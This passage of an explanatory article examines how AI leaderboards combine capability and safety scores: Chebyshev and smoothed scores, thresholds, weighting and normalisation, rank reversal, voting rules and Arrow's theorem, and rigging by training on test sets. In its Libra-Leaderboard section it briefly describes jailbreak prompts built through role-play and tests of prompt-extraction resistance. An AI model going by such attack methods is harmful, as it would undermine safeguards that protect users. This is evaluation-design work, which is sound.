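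This makes the Chebyshev score useful for exploring a front, but not every model it can select is a good choice. If the only other models are A and B, the model with 0.51 on both objectives wins at equal weights, because its largest shortfall is 0.49 and theirs is 0.50. Choosing it over A gives up 0.39 in capability to gain 0.01 in safety.

The largest shortfall can also fail to separate a model from one that dominates it. A model with scores of 0.68 and 0.75 dominates C, but both have a largest shortfall of 0.32 at equal weights. Büsing and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to add a small multiple of the total shortfall. This breaks such ties in favour of the better model, but it also lets a strong result compensate slightly for a weak one.

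For a list of finished models, the Chebyshev score is trivial to compute. Training on it is harder, because training adjusts a network in the direction that reduces a loss fastest, and this direction can change abruptly when a different objective becomes the worst. The process may then swing back and forth between objectives. Lin and colleagues replace the maximum with a smooth approximation:

g(x) = μ log(Σ exp(wᵢ(zᵢ − sᵢ(x))/μ))

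The exponential makes the largest shortfall dominate the sum, but smaller ones still affect it. The result is never below the true Chebyshev score and exceeds it by at most μ log m for m objectives, so a smaller μ gives a closer approximation. When the losses are convex, the number of steps needed to get within ε of the optimum grows in proportion to 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

Whether C wins depends on μ. At equal weights with μ = 0.1, C scores 0.229 and A 0.263, so C wins. With μ = 1, C scores 0.853 and A 0.848, and A or B comes first whatever the weights. Too much smoothing makes the rule behave much like a weighted sum. Lin and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a small enough μ lets the smooth version reach every Pareto-optimal solution, though how small depends on the problem. On a front without dents, any μ works. With positive weights, the smooth version also never selects a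 solution that is only weakly Pareto optimal. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) extends this advantage to reinforcement learning.

In one of their experiments, a single network labelled the objects in photographs of rooms, estimated depth and predicted the orientation of surfaces. Compared with separate networks for each task, training on the ordinary Chebyshev score lowered average performance by 5.67%, a plain sum raised it by 0.88%, and the smooth version raised it by 8.54%. One specialised optimiser did slightly better, at 8.91%. On a dataset of molecular properties with 11 tasks, every method did worse than separate networks, but the smooth version lost much less than the plain sum or the ordinary Chebyshev score. These results concern how easy each score is to train on, and they measure success by an average across tasks. The smooth score's ability to reach non-convex fronts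 matters more in *GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which uses it to approximate such fronts in a simulation of sharing out a city's limited resources.

### Thresholds and lexicographic order

A threshold prevents one objective from being traded off against the other. The evaluator sets a minimum for safety, discards every model below it and picks the most capable of the rest. With a minimum of 0.6, A is eliminated and C wins with a capability of 0.68, ahead of D and B. On the plot, the equal-score lines are vertical and extend upward from the threshold.

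Like the Chebyshev score, a threshold can select any Pareto-optimal model. If the minimum is set at such a model's own safety score, no eligible model has higher capability, because that model would dominate it. Among A, B, C and D, A wins for any minimum up to 0.50, C above that and up to 0.68, and B above that and up to 0.90. No model qualifies above 0.90. An evaluator who sets a threshold doesn't have to state an exchange rate, but moving the minimum from 0.50 to 0.51 changes the winner from A to C, which lowers the winning model's capability by 0.22.

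The threshold also creates a cliff. Suppose that safety is the share of 500 harmful prompts that a model refuses. A model that refuses 300 scores exactly 0.6 and is eligible, and one that refuses 299 is out, however capable it is. Sampling error alone gives a score near 0.6 a standard error of about 0.02, or 11 prompts, so a model whose true refusal rate is 0.6 would fail about half the time on fresh sets of prompts. On the safe side of the cliff, further improvement counts for nothing. B's safety score of 0.90 gives it no advantage over D's 0.60. (A later section looks at how developers use thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.)

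In a lexicographic order, the evaluator ranks the objectives by importance and consults the second only to break ties on the first, as a dictionary sorts words by first letter and then by second. The models rank B, C, D, A if safety comes first and A, C, D, B if capability does. A lexicographic order has no equal-score lines, because only models with identical scores on both objectives tie.

This is the strictest way to put safety first, and it ignores any gain elsewhere, however large. A model with a safety score of 0.901 and a capability score of 0.10 would outrank B. When scores have several decimal places, exact ties are rare, so the second objective rarely has any effect. A weighted sum can produce the same ranking. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and have two decimal places, it does so whenever the weight on safety is more than 100 times the weight on capability. The winner is therefore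 always a supported model, and C can't win, whichever objective comes first.

One might soften the rule by treating safety scores within 0.05 of each other as tied, but this can produce a cycle. Suppose three models have safety scores of 0.90, 0.86 and 0.82 and capability scores of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70. The second beats the first and the third beats the second, because each pair is tied on safety and the more capable model wins. But the first beats the third on safety, since their scores differ by 0.08. Sorting safety scores into fixed bands removes the cycle, but a tiny difference in safety can then decide the ranking of two models on either side of a band's edge.

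### Libra-Leaderboard

*Libra-Leaderboard* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025), a public leaderboard, uses distance to the ideal point to discourage lopsided models. It ranked 26 language models from 14 organisations on capability and safety together. The safety score uses 57 datasets, more than 40 of them introduced after 2023. Li and colleagues made ten of the datasets themselves by applying known attack techniques to risky prompts, for example by asking the model to play a character who would answer. Depending on the dataset, a text-matching rule, a trained classifier or another language model judges the responses.

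Li and colleagues compared three formulas for combining the two scores, as defined in the table above: the simple average, the root mean square and one minus the distance to (1, 1). They rejected the simple average because it rewards raising one score alone as much as raising both. They rejected the root mean square because a large improvement in one score can produce a high total even at the expense of the other. They chose the distance formula because they believed a measure of overall quality should reflect how well a developer has cultivated both safety and performance. They argue from the shapes of the equal-score lines and don't report how the ranking would have changed under the other two formulas.

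The chosen formula still has an exchange rate between capability and safety, which varies with a model's scores and doesn't always favour safety. A model with a capability score of 0.30 and a safety score of 0.80 is much further from the ideal on capability than on safety, so a gain of 0.01 on capability makes up for a loss of about 0.03 on safety. Encouraging balance therefore favours capability when a model is safe but weak, as small open models could be. Someone who wanted to protect safety in particular would need to give it a larger weight or set a threshold for it.

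The formula also applies only at the last step. The safety score it uses is a plain average over the datasets, so high scores on some can fully offset low scores on others. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the top-ranked model, averages 0.90 on safety but scores 0.25 on prompt-extraction robustness, which tests whether a model can resist attempts to make it reveal its hidden instructions. GPT-4o scores 0.85 on the same test and averages 0.88. If Claude 3.5 Haiku had matched GPT-4o there, its average would have risen by only about 0.01, because the test is one of 57.

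A plain average also weights each kind of test by its number of datasets. Li and colleagues class 33 of the 57 datasets as direct risky prompts, 18 as adversarial attacks, 4 as attacks that set one instruction against another, and 2 as tests of over-refusal, so over-refusal makes up about 3.5% of the safety score. Llama-3-8B scores 0.50 on those two tests and still averages 0.82. Applying the distance formula across the four kinds of test would have penalised such gaps more heavily, in keeping with their reason for choosing it.

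LibrAI, a start-up based at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, launched the leaderboard publicly in February 2025, according to MBZUAI's *Highlighting LLM safety* (2025). Li and colleagues had planned to draw new test questions every quarter and publish the old ones. They had also planned to add users' votes from an online arena where people could attack two anonymous models side by side. No later edition of the results seems to have been published. In April 2026, a copy of the documentation for *LibrA-Eval*, the leaderboard's testing software, still listed the original paper as the one to cite, though the models tested in that paper are now several generations old.

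## Where do weights come from, and how much do they decide?

The last section compared scoring rules using equal weights for capability and safety, but the models' scores don't require equal weights. Anyone who publishes a combined score has to choose weights, so it matters what the weights mean and how people choose them.

### Weights as exchange rates

In a weighted sum, the ratio of two weights is the amount of one score that makes up for one unit of the other, so it depends on the units. Suppose an evaluator measured capability by a rating such as LMArena's, on which models can differ by tens or hundreds of points, and safety by the fraction of harmful requests refused, from 0 to 1. Equal weights would then make one rating point worth as much as the difference between a model that never refuses a harmful request and one that always does.

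People often read weights as statements of importance. *Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy for Information Retrieval Benchmarking* (2022), a paper on leaderboards for search systems, describes them as reflecting the relative importance of each dimension. But importance has no units. If a buyer says that safety is twice as important as capability, the evaluator might set the weights at 2/3 and 1/3. If the systems' safety scores range only from 0.90 to 0.92 and their capability scores from 0.30 to 0.90, safety can change the weighted sum by at most 0.013 and capability by at most 0.20. The ranking will depend almost entirely on capability, which may suit the buyer but isn't what "twice as important" suggests.

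Asking about specific amounts is safer. If the buyer would give up at most 0.05 of capability to raise safety from 0.50 to 0.60, then w × 0.05 = (1 − w) × 0.10, and the weight on capability, w, is 2/3. A buyer who had called safety more important might be surprised by that result, and could then reconsider either the answer or the claim.

Edalatpanah (2026) points out in *PEJWAK* that the meaning of weights also depends on the scoring rule. In a geometric mean, weights apply to percentage changes instead of absolute ones. In an ordered weighted average, they apply to a model's best score, its second-best score and so on, rather than to named objectives. An evaluator who switches rules but keeps the same weights therefore changes the preferences that the score represents.

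### When does a sum fit someone's preferences?

Some preferences can't be represented by any set of weights. In any additive score, a result that two models share contributes the same amount to both totals, so it can't affect which of them ranks higher. An additive score can therefore represent a person's preferences only if the trade-offs they accept among some objectives don't depend on the scores for the others, a condition called preferential independence.

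An additive score assumes that the trade-off between two objectives doesn't depend on the level of a third, which can easily be false for safety. Suppose a buyer compares models on helpfulness, refusal of plainly worded harmful requests and resistance to jailbreaks. Model P scores 0.90 on helpfulness and 0.70 on refusal, and model Q scores 0.80 and 0.90. If both resist 95% of jailbreaks, the buyer may prefer Q, because its refusals will mostly hold. If both resist only 5%, a determined attacker can get around Q's refusals about as easily as P's, and the buyer may prefer P for its helpfulness. Both preferences are reasonable, but an additive score must rank P and Q the same way in both cases. The geometric mean and the distance to the ideal point have the same limitation, because changing a score that both models share can't reverse their order.

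If there are three or more objectives and every group of them is preferentially independent of the rest, then some additive score fits the preferences, given technical assumptions such as continuity. (Two objectives require a further consistency condition.) For three objectives, the score has the form v₁(s₁) + v₂(s₂) + v₃(s₃), where each v can be a curve. A weighted sum requires each v to be a straight line, so that a gain of 0.01 in safety is worth the same at every level.

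The simplest remedy is to redefine the objectives. The buyer in the example could replace refusal and jailbreak resistance with a single score, the share of harmful requests that the model still refuses when people try to get around its training. Another remedy is to use a rule that allows for interactions, such as the Choquet integral. It assigns a number to every group of objectives, so it can make refusal worth more in combination with resistance. Edalatpanah notes that it needs 2ⁿ − 2 such numbers for n objectives. That is 6 for the buyer's three scores and 510 for the nine kinds of risk in *DeepSight*, which is far too many to sensibly supply by hand. Edalatpanah's own rule needs only one set of weights. It blends each score with an average of the same model's scores before adding the results, so the trade-off between two objectives can depend on a third. However, the formula sets the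 form of that dependence without any input from the buyer.

### Hidden weights in the scaling

Evaluators usually put scores on a common scale before adding them. A popular method, min-max scaling, gives 0 to the lowest score on the list and 1 to the highest:

scaled score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

In the four-model example, the scores in both columns range from 0.50 to 0.90. The table shows the equally weighted average of the scaled scores, first for the original four models and then with a weak model, F, added.

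| Model | Capability | Safety | Scaled average without F | Scaled average with F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.5875 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.4375 |
| F | 0.10 | 0.85 | – | 0.4375 |

B dominates F, so nobody who accepts the two scores would choose F. Yet adding F puts C ahead of A and breaks the tie between A and B. F's capability of 0.10 widens the range of capability scores from 0.40 to 0.80, which halves the contribution of each point of capability to the weighted sum. The nominal weights are still equal, but on the original scores they now amount to 1/3 for capability and 2/3 for safety. In general, the effective weight on a score is proportional to its nominal weight divided by its range.

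Decision analysts call this rank reversal. According to *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025), systematic study of it began with Belton and Gear's work on the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which derives weights and scores from pairwise comparisons. They showed that adding a dominated or nearly identical option could change the order of the original ones. Later work found the problem in other methods too. In a worked example on choosing a supplier, Edalatpanah traced it to the normalisation step.

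Standardising the scores doesn't solve this problem. A z-score subtracts the column's average and divides by its standard deviation, which also depends on the models in the list. With z-scores and equal nominal weights, including F would lower the effective weight on capability from 0.50 to about 0.36, and C would again overtake A. *An Analysis of Fusion Functions for Hybrid Retrieval* (2022), which studies search engines that combine two relevance scores, proves that for any given query, every weight on min-max scores has a counterpart on z-scores that produces the same ranking. Choosing between the two scalings while keeping the nominal weights fixed therefore amounts to choosing weights.

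Fixing the ends of the scale in advance prevents this kind of reversal, just as a fixed ideal point does for distances. For a quantity without natural limits, the evaluator can use reference points outside the competition. *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) does this for AI agents that run a simulated online clothes shop. It sets 0 at the asset growth of a script that only lets time pass, and 1 at the asset growth of the best scripted shopkeeper. A new agent can't move either point, so the exchange rate between money and service is stable. But the rate isn't neutral, because the distance between the points still determines how much money is worth a given improvement in service.

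### Duplicated tests

Weights also shift when a benchmark includes several versions of the same test. Suppose a leaderboard averages one mathematics test, which measures capability, and one safety test. It then adds a second mathematics test, on which every model gets the same score as on the first. Each test now has a weight of 1/3, so capability's weight rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Model A's average rises from 0.70 to 0.77 and model B's falls from 0.70 to 0.63, although the added test gives no new information about either model.

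Leaving a test out sets its weight to 0. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) recalculated the rankings of about 55 models on SuperGLUE, then a standard set of eight language tasks, using only four tasks at a time. The 70 possible combinations produced six different winners, and nearly 60 of the 70 rankings differed in their top three places. The models were mostly variants of similar designs, which probably made their order easier to change.

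*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2026) proposes a way to weight tests so that adding duplicates of a test doesn't increase their combined weight. The designer places each test as a point in a space where similar tests lie close together, and draws a ball of fixed radius around each point. Every location inside at least one ball is worth the same amount of credit, which is split equally among the tests whose balls contain it. A test's weight is its share of the total credit.

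If the two mathematics tests are identical, their balls coincide and each test gets half of every vote there. The safety test is far away and shares none of its votes. The weights are therefore 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, which brings capability's total back to 1/2. If the mathematics tests are only similar, and half of each ball overlaps the other, the weights are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Capability's total rises to 0.6 because the second test provides some new information.

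Berriaud and Wattenhofer prove that these weights have several properties they want from any such method. For example, every test has some weight, nearly identical tests have nearly equal weights, and adding a near-copy of one test barely affects the weights of tests far from it. The proof covers ordinary Euclidean space. With many tests, the volumes are hard to calculate exactly, so Berriaud and Wattenhofer estimate them from random points.

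The designer still has to supply the measure of similarity. A poor choice, such as the correlation between models' scores, might count a capability test and a safety test as near-duplicates merely because the best-funded developers do well on both. The method also spreads weight evenly across distinct kinds of test. It can prevent a leaderboard from accidentally overweighting capability, but it gives no basis for weighting safety at 0.5 rather than 0.8.

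### Who chooses the numbers?

Equal weights are the most common default and need the least explanation, but they depend on what the designer counts as one item. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026), which scores countries on how they govern AI, gives equal weight to the indicators within each group. Adeleke, Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the indicator on fairness and non-discrimination is somewhat redundant, because its correlation with the dimension it belongs to is 0.93. They considered giving it less weight and environmental impact more, but kept equal weights because these were simpler and easier to communicate.

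The index's team relied on expert judgment to weight the larger components. For the first edition, members of the core team each divided 100 points among the components, considering relevance to responsible AI, relevance to policy and the quality of the data. Government frameworks and actions received 80% of the weight. The 2026 edition reorganises the components and gives 60% to government policy, 10% to civil society and 30% to enabling conditions such as the rule of law. Civil society's share is low partly because data about it vary in quality between countries, and the team hopes to raise it as the data improve. This is a sensible way to limit error, but because the 10% also reflects data quality, readers can't infer from it how much government policy the team thinks a given amount of civil society activity is worth.

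Statistical methods derive weights from the scores themselves or use the scores to check weights chosen another way, because a component's weight can differ greatly from its influence on the result. *Ratings and rankings* (2011) measures influence as the expected fall in the variance of the combined score if one component were held fixed. For example, two capability tests might have a correlation of 0.9, with a safety test unrelated to either. If all three are standardised and equally weighted, and the relationships are linear, fixing one capability test removes about 75% of the variance, while fixing the safety test removes about 21%. For all three to have the same influence, the safety test would need a weight of about 0.49, close to the clone-robust weight it would have if the capability tests were exact duplicates.

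*Ratings and rankings* found that, for most of the ratings it examined, no weights would produce the influence the designers intended. *Purely analytic composites* (2026) gives an algebraic method for making each component's relative contribution to the variance equal to its chosen weight. Both approaches depend on which models are in the sample, and variance does not show how much the differences between models should matter. If every model were equally safe, safety would have no influence at any weight, and a statistical method that raised its weight in response would only magnify noise.

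A fourth option is to let readers set the weights. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) ranked language models by a "Dynascore" with adjustable weights, which combined five measurements: performance, speed, memory saved, fairness and robustness. Fairness was the share of a model's answers that stayed the same when names or pronouns in the text changed, and robustness was a similar test with misspellings and rewording.

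Ma and colleagues first tried to convert every measurement into units of performance. They sorted the models by performance and divided the difference in memory, for example, between each model and the next by their difference in performance. The average of these ratios was the exchange rate. They then gave performance half of the weight and the other four measurements an eighth each, avoiding equal weights because these would favour models that are fast and small but useless.

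The Dynascore avoids z-scores for a good reason. One baseline always gave the most common answer, which made it tiny, fast and perfectly consistent. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, its performance was 32.41, compared with 67.16 for T5, a capable model that uses a lot of memory. The average z-score still ranked the baseline higher, at 0.10 against −0.07 for T5. The Dynascore put T5 well ahead, at 37.53 against 22.78.

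But a single pair of models can distort the average exchange rate. T5 and its neighbour ALBERT were only 0.13 points apart in performance but more than 8 gigabytes apart in memory, which implies a rate of about 65 gigabytes per point. On the published figures, that pair raises the average from about 1.4 gigabytes per point to about 12, so a gigabyte saved is worth about 0.08 points of performance instead of 0.7. The outlier that lowered T5's score so much under z-scores therefore gives memory almost no weight in the Dynascore. The rates also change whenever someone adds a model.

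Ma and colleagues describe these rates as a starting point for users to adjust. The adjustments had visible effects. On a task about judging sentiment, moving weight to speed and memory lifted FastText, a small and much less accurate model, from last place to third. Sliders of this kind make the weights explicit and let a phone maker and a hospital see different rankings. They work well only if the units are clear, since a user who doubles the weight on memory needs to know what a gigabyte was worth before. (Some evaluators and developers also change weights over time, which a later section covers.)

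### How far do rankings move?

Two recent benchmarks for AI agents include tests of their own weights, and the rankings stayed largely stable. StoreBench gives 70% of the weight to business results, 20% to reliability in handling orders and returns, and 10% to attendance throughout the simulated period. Raghuvanshi and colleagues reranked seven models with weights of 50%, 40% and 10%, and again with business results alone. The top four and last place stayed the same. With 40% of the weight on reliability, GPT-5.6 Sol overtook Gemini 3.8 Flash by 0.619 to 0.608, after trailing by 0.538 to 0.552 under the original weights.

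The component scores explain the stability. All seven models have full marks for attendance, so its weight makes no difference. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks first and leads every other model on both business and reliability. Each model after it also leads all those below it on both, except that GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash each lead the other on one component. No choice of positive weights could change the rest of the order, and neither could any other rule that rewards improvement on each component.

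The comparison with people is more fragile. Human experts averaged 0.708 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 0.700 because they were more reliable (0.944 against 0.852), although their business results were slightly worse (0.599 against 0.614). With the weight on attendance kept at 10%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would lead if business had more than about 77% of the weight. The choice of which attempts to count matters more here than the weights. The human average uses retries or replacements for three of the 33 trials, and counting the earliest completed attempts instead lowers it to 0.656, behind two of the models.

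Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *CogArena*. They had four models take part in online psychology experiments through a web browser, and weighted whether each model finished at 15%, its accuracy at 35% and whether its answers showed patterns typical of people at 50%. The four models ranked in the same order under three alternative weightings, including one that counted only the human-like patterns. But many sessions ended too early to test those patterns properly. When Fernandez and colleagues averaged only the sessions with enough data, Qwen3-VL-235B rose from 26.4 to 48.3 and from fourth place to third.

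Results for the *Global Index on Responsible AI* were less stable. An independent audit recalculated the ranking of 135 countries in 47 ways, using every combination of seven normalisation methods, three sets of weights and two kinds of average, plus five rank-based methods (discussed in the next section). Changing the normalisation while keeping the arithmetic average had little effect. Changing the weights had more, particularly a switch to equal weights, which more than triples civil society's share. Because many countries have scores of zero or very uneven profiles, geometric averages were among the choices that moved countries furthest, even though the auditors added 50 points to each component before multiplying to soften the effect.

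Even without the geometric averages and other non-linear methods, about 35% of countries moved by more than ten places. Norway was first throughout the range Adeleke and colleagues report, while South Africa, officially 77th, placed anywhere from 48th to 79th. Positions in the middle of a long list change more easily because many countries there have similar scores.

Whether weights matter depends mainly on whether the scores rise and fall together. Since positive weights can't reverse a lead on every objective, only the remaining pairs are open to dispute. If two scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the chance that one of two randomly chosen models leads on both is

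1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

This gives 86% for a correlation of 0.9 and 14% for −0.9. *PropensityBench* reports a correlation of 0.10 between its safety measure and LMArena ratings, which gives 53%, so the weights would decide the order of nearly half of all pairs. The stability of StoreBench and CogArena is therefore little reason to expect stability when combining safety with capability. In both benchmarks, the components mostly measure how well an agent does the same job, and an agent that gives up early tends to lose marks on several of them.

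### Counting the weights under which each model wins

Testing only two or three sets of weights can miss the points where the ranking changes. An evaluator can instead consider all possible weights and report how often each model ranks first. *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (2023) traces this method, known as SMAA, to work by Lahdelma and colleagues in 1998. With two objectives, these frequencies can be calculated from the weights at which the models' weighted sums cross. The results below for A, B and C assume that every weight on capability between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

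| Model | First | Second | Third | Average weight on capability when first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 5% | 45% | 0.75 |
| B | 50% | 5% | 45% | 0.25 |
| C | 0% | 90% | 10% | none |

In the full table, C ranks second under most weights, while A and B each rank last almost half the time. A buyer who doesn't know which weights a committee will adopt might reasonably prefer C, even though it would look worthless if only first places were counted.

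The last column gives the average of all the weights that put each model first, which *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) calls the central weights. These describe the kind of buyer a model suits. For example, a buyer can look at the 0.75 for A and ask whether they value capability that highly. When the scores are uncertain, the method also gives how often a model comes first at its central weights.

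With more than two objectives, a computer can estimate the share of weightings under which each system wins by drawing weights at random and counting the wins. Ten thousand draws give each share a standard error of at most half a percentage point. In StoreBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wins under all positive weights when compared only with other models. When the human experts are included, it wins under about 14% of weightings and the experts win under the other 86%. These shares are more informative than the original gap of 0.008 between the model and the experts, but the doubts about how the human results were selected still apply.

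The share of weights under which a model wins is not the probability that it is best, because the calculation treats all weights as equally likely, including those that nobody would defend. The share also depends on the scaling. If the safety scores were in percentages and capability stayed between 0 and 1, A would win under only about 1% of the weights. The evaluator should therefore fix the scales first and then exclude weights that no intended reader holds. If everyone involved agrees that the weight on capability should lie between 0.4 and 0.8, A wins under 75% of the remaining weights and B under 25%. If they agree that a point of safety is worth more than a point of capability, B wins under all the remaining weights, and they don't need to settle on an exact number.

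## Can rankings be combined without choosing weights?

Ranks have no units, so combining them avoids the exchange rates that a weighted sum needs. The choice of normalisation also makes no difference, because normalising a benchmark's scores doesn't change the order of the models. The evaluator can treat each benchmark as a voter and each model as a candidate, and combine the rankings with a voting rule. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov et al., 2022) proposes eight such rules, partly because quantities such as performance and computational efficiency have no natural common scale.

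### Counting votes

Under the Borda count, a model gets one point on each benchmark for every model ranked below it. In the example of A, B, C and D, where the benchmarks are capability and safety, C is second on both and gets 2 + 2 = 4 points. A and B get 3 each and D gets 2. So C comes first, which no weighted sum can achieve. But this result depends on including D, a model that C dominates. Without D, the other three models tie with 2 points each.

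Mean win rate is the share of rivals that a model beats on a benchmark, averaged over m benchmarks:

mean win rate(x) = (1/m) Σᵢ (number of models x beats on benchmark i) / (n − 1)

If there are no ties, this is the Borda count divided by m(n − 1), so both rules give the same ranking.

A Condorcet winner is a model that beats each of the others on a majority of benchmarks. There may not be one, as with these three invented models:

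| Place | Capability | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | G | H | J |
| Second | H | J | G |
| Third | J | G | H |

G beats H on capability and helpfulness, H beats J on capability and safety, and J beats G on safety and helpfulness, so the majority preferences form a cycle. The Borda count gives each of the three models 3 points.

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found a cycle in data from HELM, a family of leaderboards run by Stanford University. They compared models on a set of formal logic questions, counting accuracy, speed and brevity as one vote each. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. When the team searched other sets of three metrics, they found cycles in 51 of the subjects.

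### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule can avoid all such problems. In terms of benchmarks, if there are at least three models and two benchmarks, no rule meets all of these conditions:

- It accepts any combination of rankings and always returns a complete ranking without cycles.
- If every benchmark ranks x above y, the combined ranking does too.
- The order of x and y depends only on how each benchmark orders those two, and not on any other model. This is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.
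- No single benchmark is a dictator, meaning that its order for every pair prevails whatever the other benchmarks show.

The second condition requires the combined ranking to respect Pareto dominance when one model is strictly better on everything. Dominance also meets the third and fourth conditions. It fails only the first, because it leaves pairs such as A and B unranked. The impossibility therefore arises when the evaluator also wants to rank the remaining pairs.

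Each familiar rule fails a different condition. Mean win rate violates independence, as C's dependence on D shows. Pairwise majority satisfies independence but can produce cycles. A lexicographic order with safety first avoids both problems but makes safety a dictator.

The theorem doesn't cover weighted sums, because they use the size of the scores as well as their order. On fixed scales they satisfy independence, but they need an exchange rate between objectives. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) adds that an average rewards progress on easy tasks more than on hard ones, even when all the scores use the same scale.

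### Diverse benchmarks and unstable rankings

Arrow's theorem proves that a problem can occur but doesn't establish how large it is in practice. To measure it, Zhang and Hardt compared two properties of existing benchmarks, diversity and sensitivity. Diversity is how much the order of the models varies between tasks. It is 0 when all the tasks give the same order and close to 1 when the orders look random. Sensitivity is how much the combined ranking can shift after a change that should be irrelevant.

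For leaderboards that use win rates, the irrelevant change Zhang and Hardt made was to add weaker models. They kept the top fifth of each leaderboard and searched the rest for a group of models that, when added, would change the order of the top fifth as much as possible. For leaderboards that use average scores, they replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This moves every model's score on the task towards chance level without changing the expected order of the models on that task. Mathematically, it is the same as giving the task less weight.

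More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive in both groups. The correlation between diversity and sensitivity, measured as the share of model pairs that changed order, was 0.96 across the seven benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 across the eleven that use win rates. Open LLM, which has six varied tasks, was among the most sensitive. One of its 100 models could move about 45 places even when at least half of each task's answers stayed intact, which limits differences in weight to a factor of two.

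These are the worst changes that a search could find, so ordinary updates would usually have smaller effects. The movements can also be small in absolute terms. On over half of the win-rate leaderboards, a model could move through at least half of the available places. But half of the available places meant only two places on seven of the eleven leaderboards, because they had 26 models and the top fifth was about five.

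Rofin and colleagues tested a more ordinary case by adding systems to a leaderboard in random order. With 30 systems on GLUE, a set of language tasks, new systems changed the order of those already ranked about eight times per run under the Borda count. This happened about three times under the Copeland rule, which subtracts a system's majority defeats from its majority wins, and never under the arithmetic mean.

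A benchmark that repeated one task many times would be perfectly stable, so stability alone is not much of a goal. The finding matters for safety because a leaderboard that combines capability, refusals and over-refusal is diverse by design. Replacing scores with ranks wouldn't remove the disagreement between those measures.

### When do majorities agree?

Arrow's first condition requires a rule to handle every possible combination of rankings, including ones that never occur. Gordienko and colleagues therefore looked in real rankings for three patterns that guarantee a consistent result from pairwise majority.

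Rankings are *single-peaked* if the models can be arranged in a line so that each metric's ranking has one peak and falls on either side. For example, the models might run from small to large, with speed highest at one end and accuracy highest near the other. Among any three models, the one between the other two then never comes last on any metric. The rankings of A, C and B on capability and safety are single-peaked because C is second on both, but those of G, H and J are not, because each model comes last on one metric.

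Rankings are *group-separable* if every set of three or more models can be split into two groups so that each metric ranks one group entirely above the other. Metrics can differ on which group ranks higher. The third pattern is near-consensus, where any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models. Near-consensus rules out cycles with three or more metrics, while the other two patterns rule them out when the number of metrics is odd.

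The team tested 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics on HELM's MMLU data. In 46.5% of these combinations, at least one pattern held in all 57 subjects. When each subject was considered separately, pairwise majority gave a consistent ranking in about 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings.

However, four of the six available metrics were slightly different ways of counting correct answers. The results depend heavily on how many of those a set contains:

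| Three metrics used | Single-peaked | Consistent majority ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Three for accuracy | 99.98% | 100% |
| Two for accuracy, one for efficiency | 82.39% | 99.94% |
| One for accuracy, two for efficiency | 39.79% | 80.84% |

The second row is less encouraging than it looks. Its two accuracy metrics nearly always agree and so outvote the efficiency metric, which means the ranking is consistent mainly because efficiency has little effect on it. The last row is closer to a real conflict between objectives, and its majorities failed to give a consistent ranking in almost a fifth of cases. None of the six metrics measured safety.

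Results were weaker on OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning datasets. Only four of 80 datasets met any of the three conditions, though 40 still produced a consistent ranking. On another 21, one model beat every other even though the full ranking contained a cycle. For the remaining 19, Gordienko and colleagues recommend a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. This narrowed the choice on 18 of them. For G, H and J, the shortlist would include all three.

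### Training on the test

Voting theory can also be used to measure how easily a developer could cheat. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, consider a developer who trains a model on some of a benchmark's datasets. In their experiments, the model then gets a perfect score on those datasets, and all other scores stay the same. This resembles bribing some voters to rank one candidate first. A rule's robustness is the smallest number of datasets the developer must train on for the model to reach first place.

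Finding that number can be extremely hard in the worst case under the Borda count or mean win rate, but standard software can find it for leaderboards of realistic size. The team calculated it for each of 22 models on MMLU and 4,507 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks. The table gives the median across models.

| Rule | MMLU, 57 subjects | BIG-Bench Hard, 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
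| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

The arithmetic mean is vulnerable to cheating because a large gain on one task can offset shortfalls on others. Suppose that the leader scores 0.70 on all 57 subjects and a middling model scores 0.50. If the middling model's developer trains it on the test for one subject and it gets a perfect score, it beats the leader by 0.30 on that subject, which more than offsets a shortfall of 0.20 on another. Training on 23 subjects is enough to overtake the leader. Mean win rate counts a lead of 0.30 the same as a lead of 0.001. If there are 22 models and, before any cheating, the leader beats all 21 rivals on every subject while the middling model beats 10, the developer has to train on 53 of the 57 subjects.

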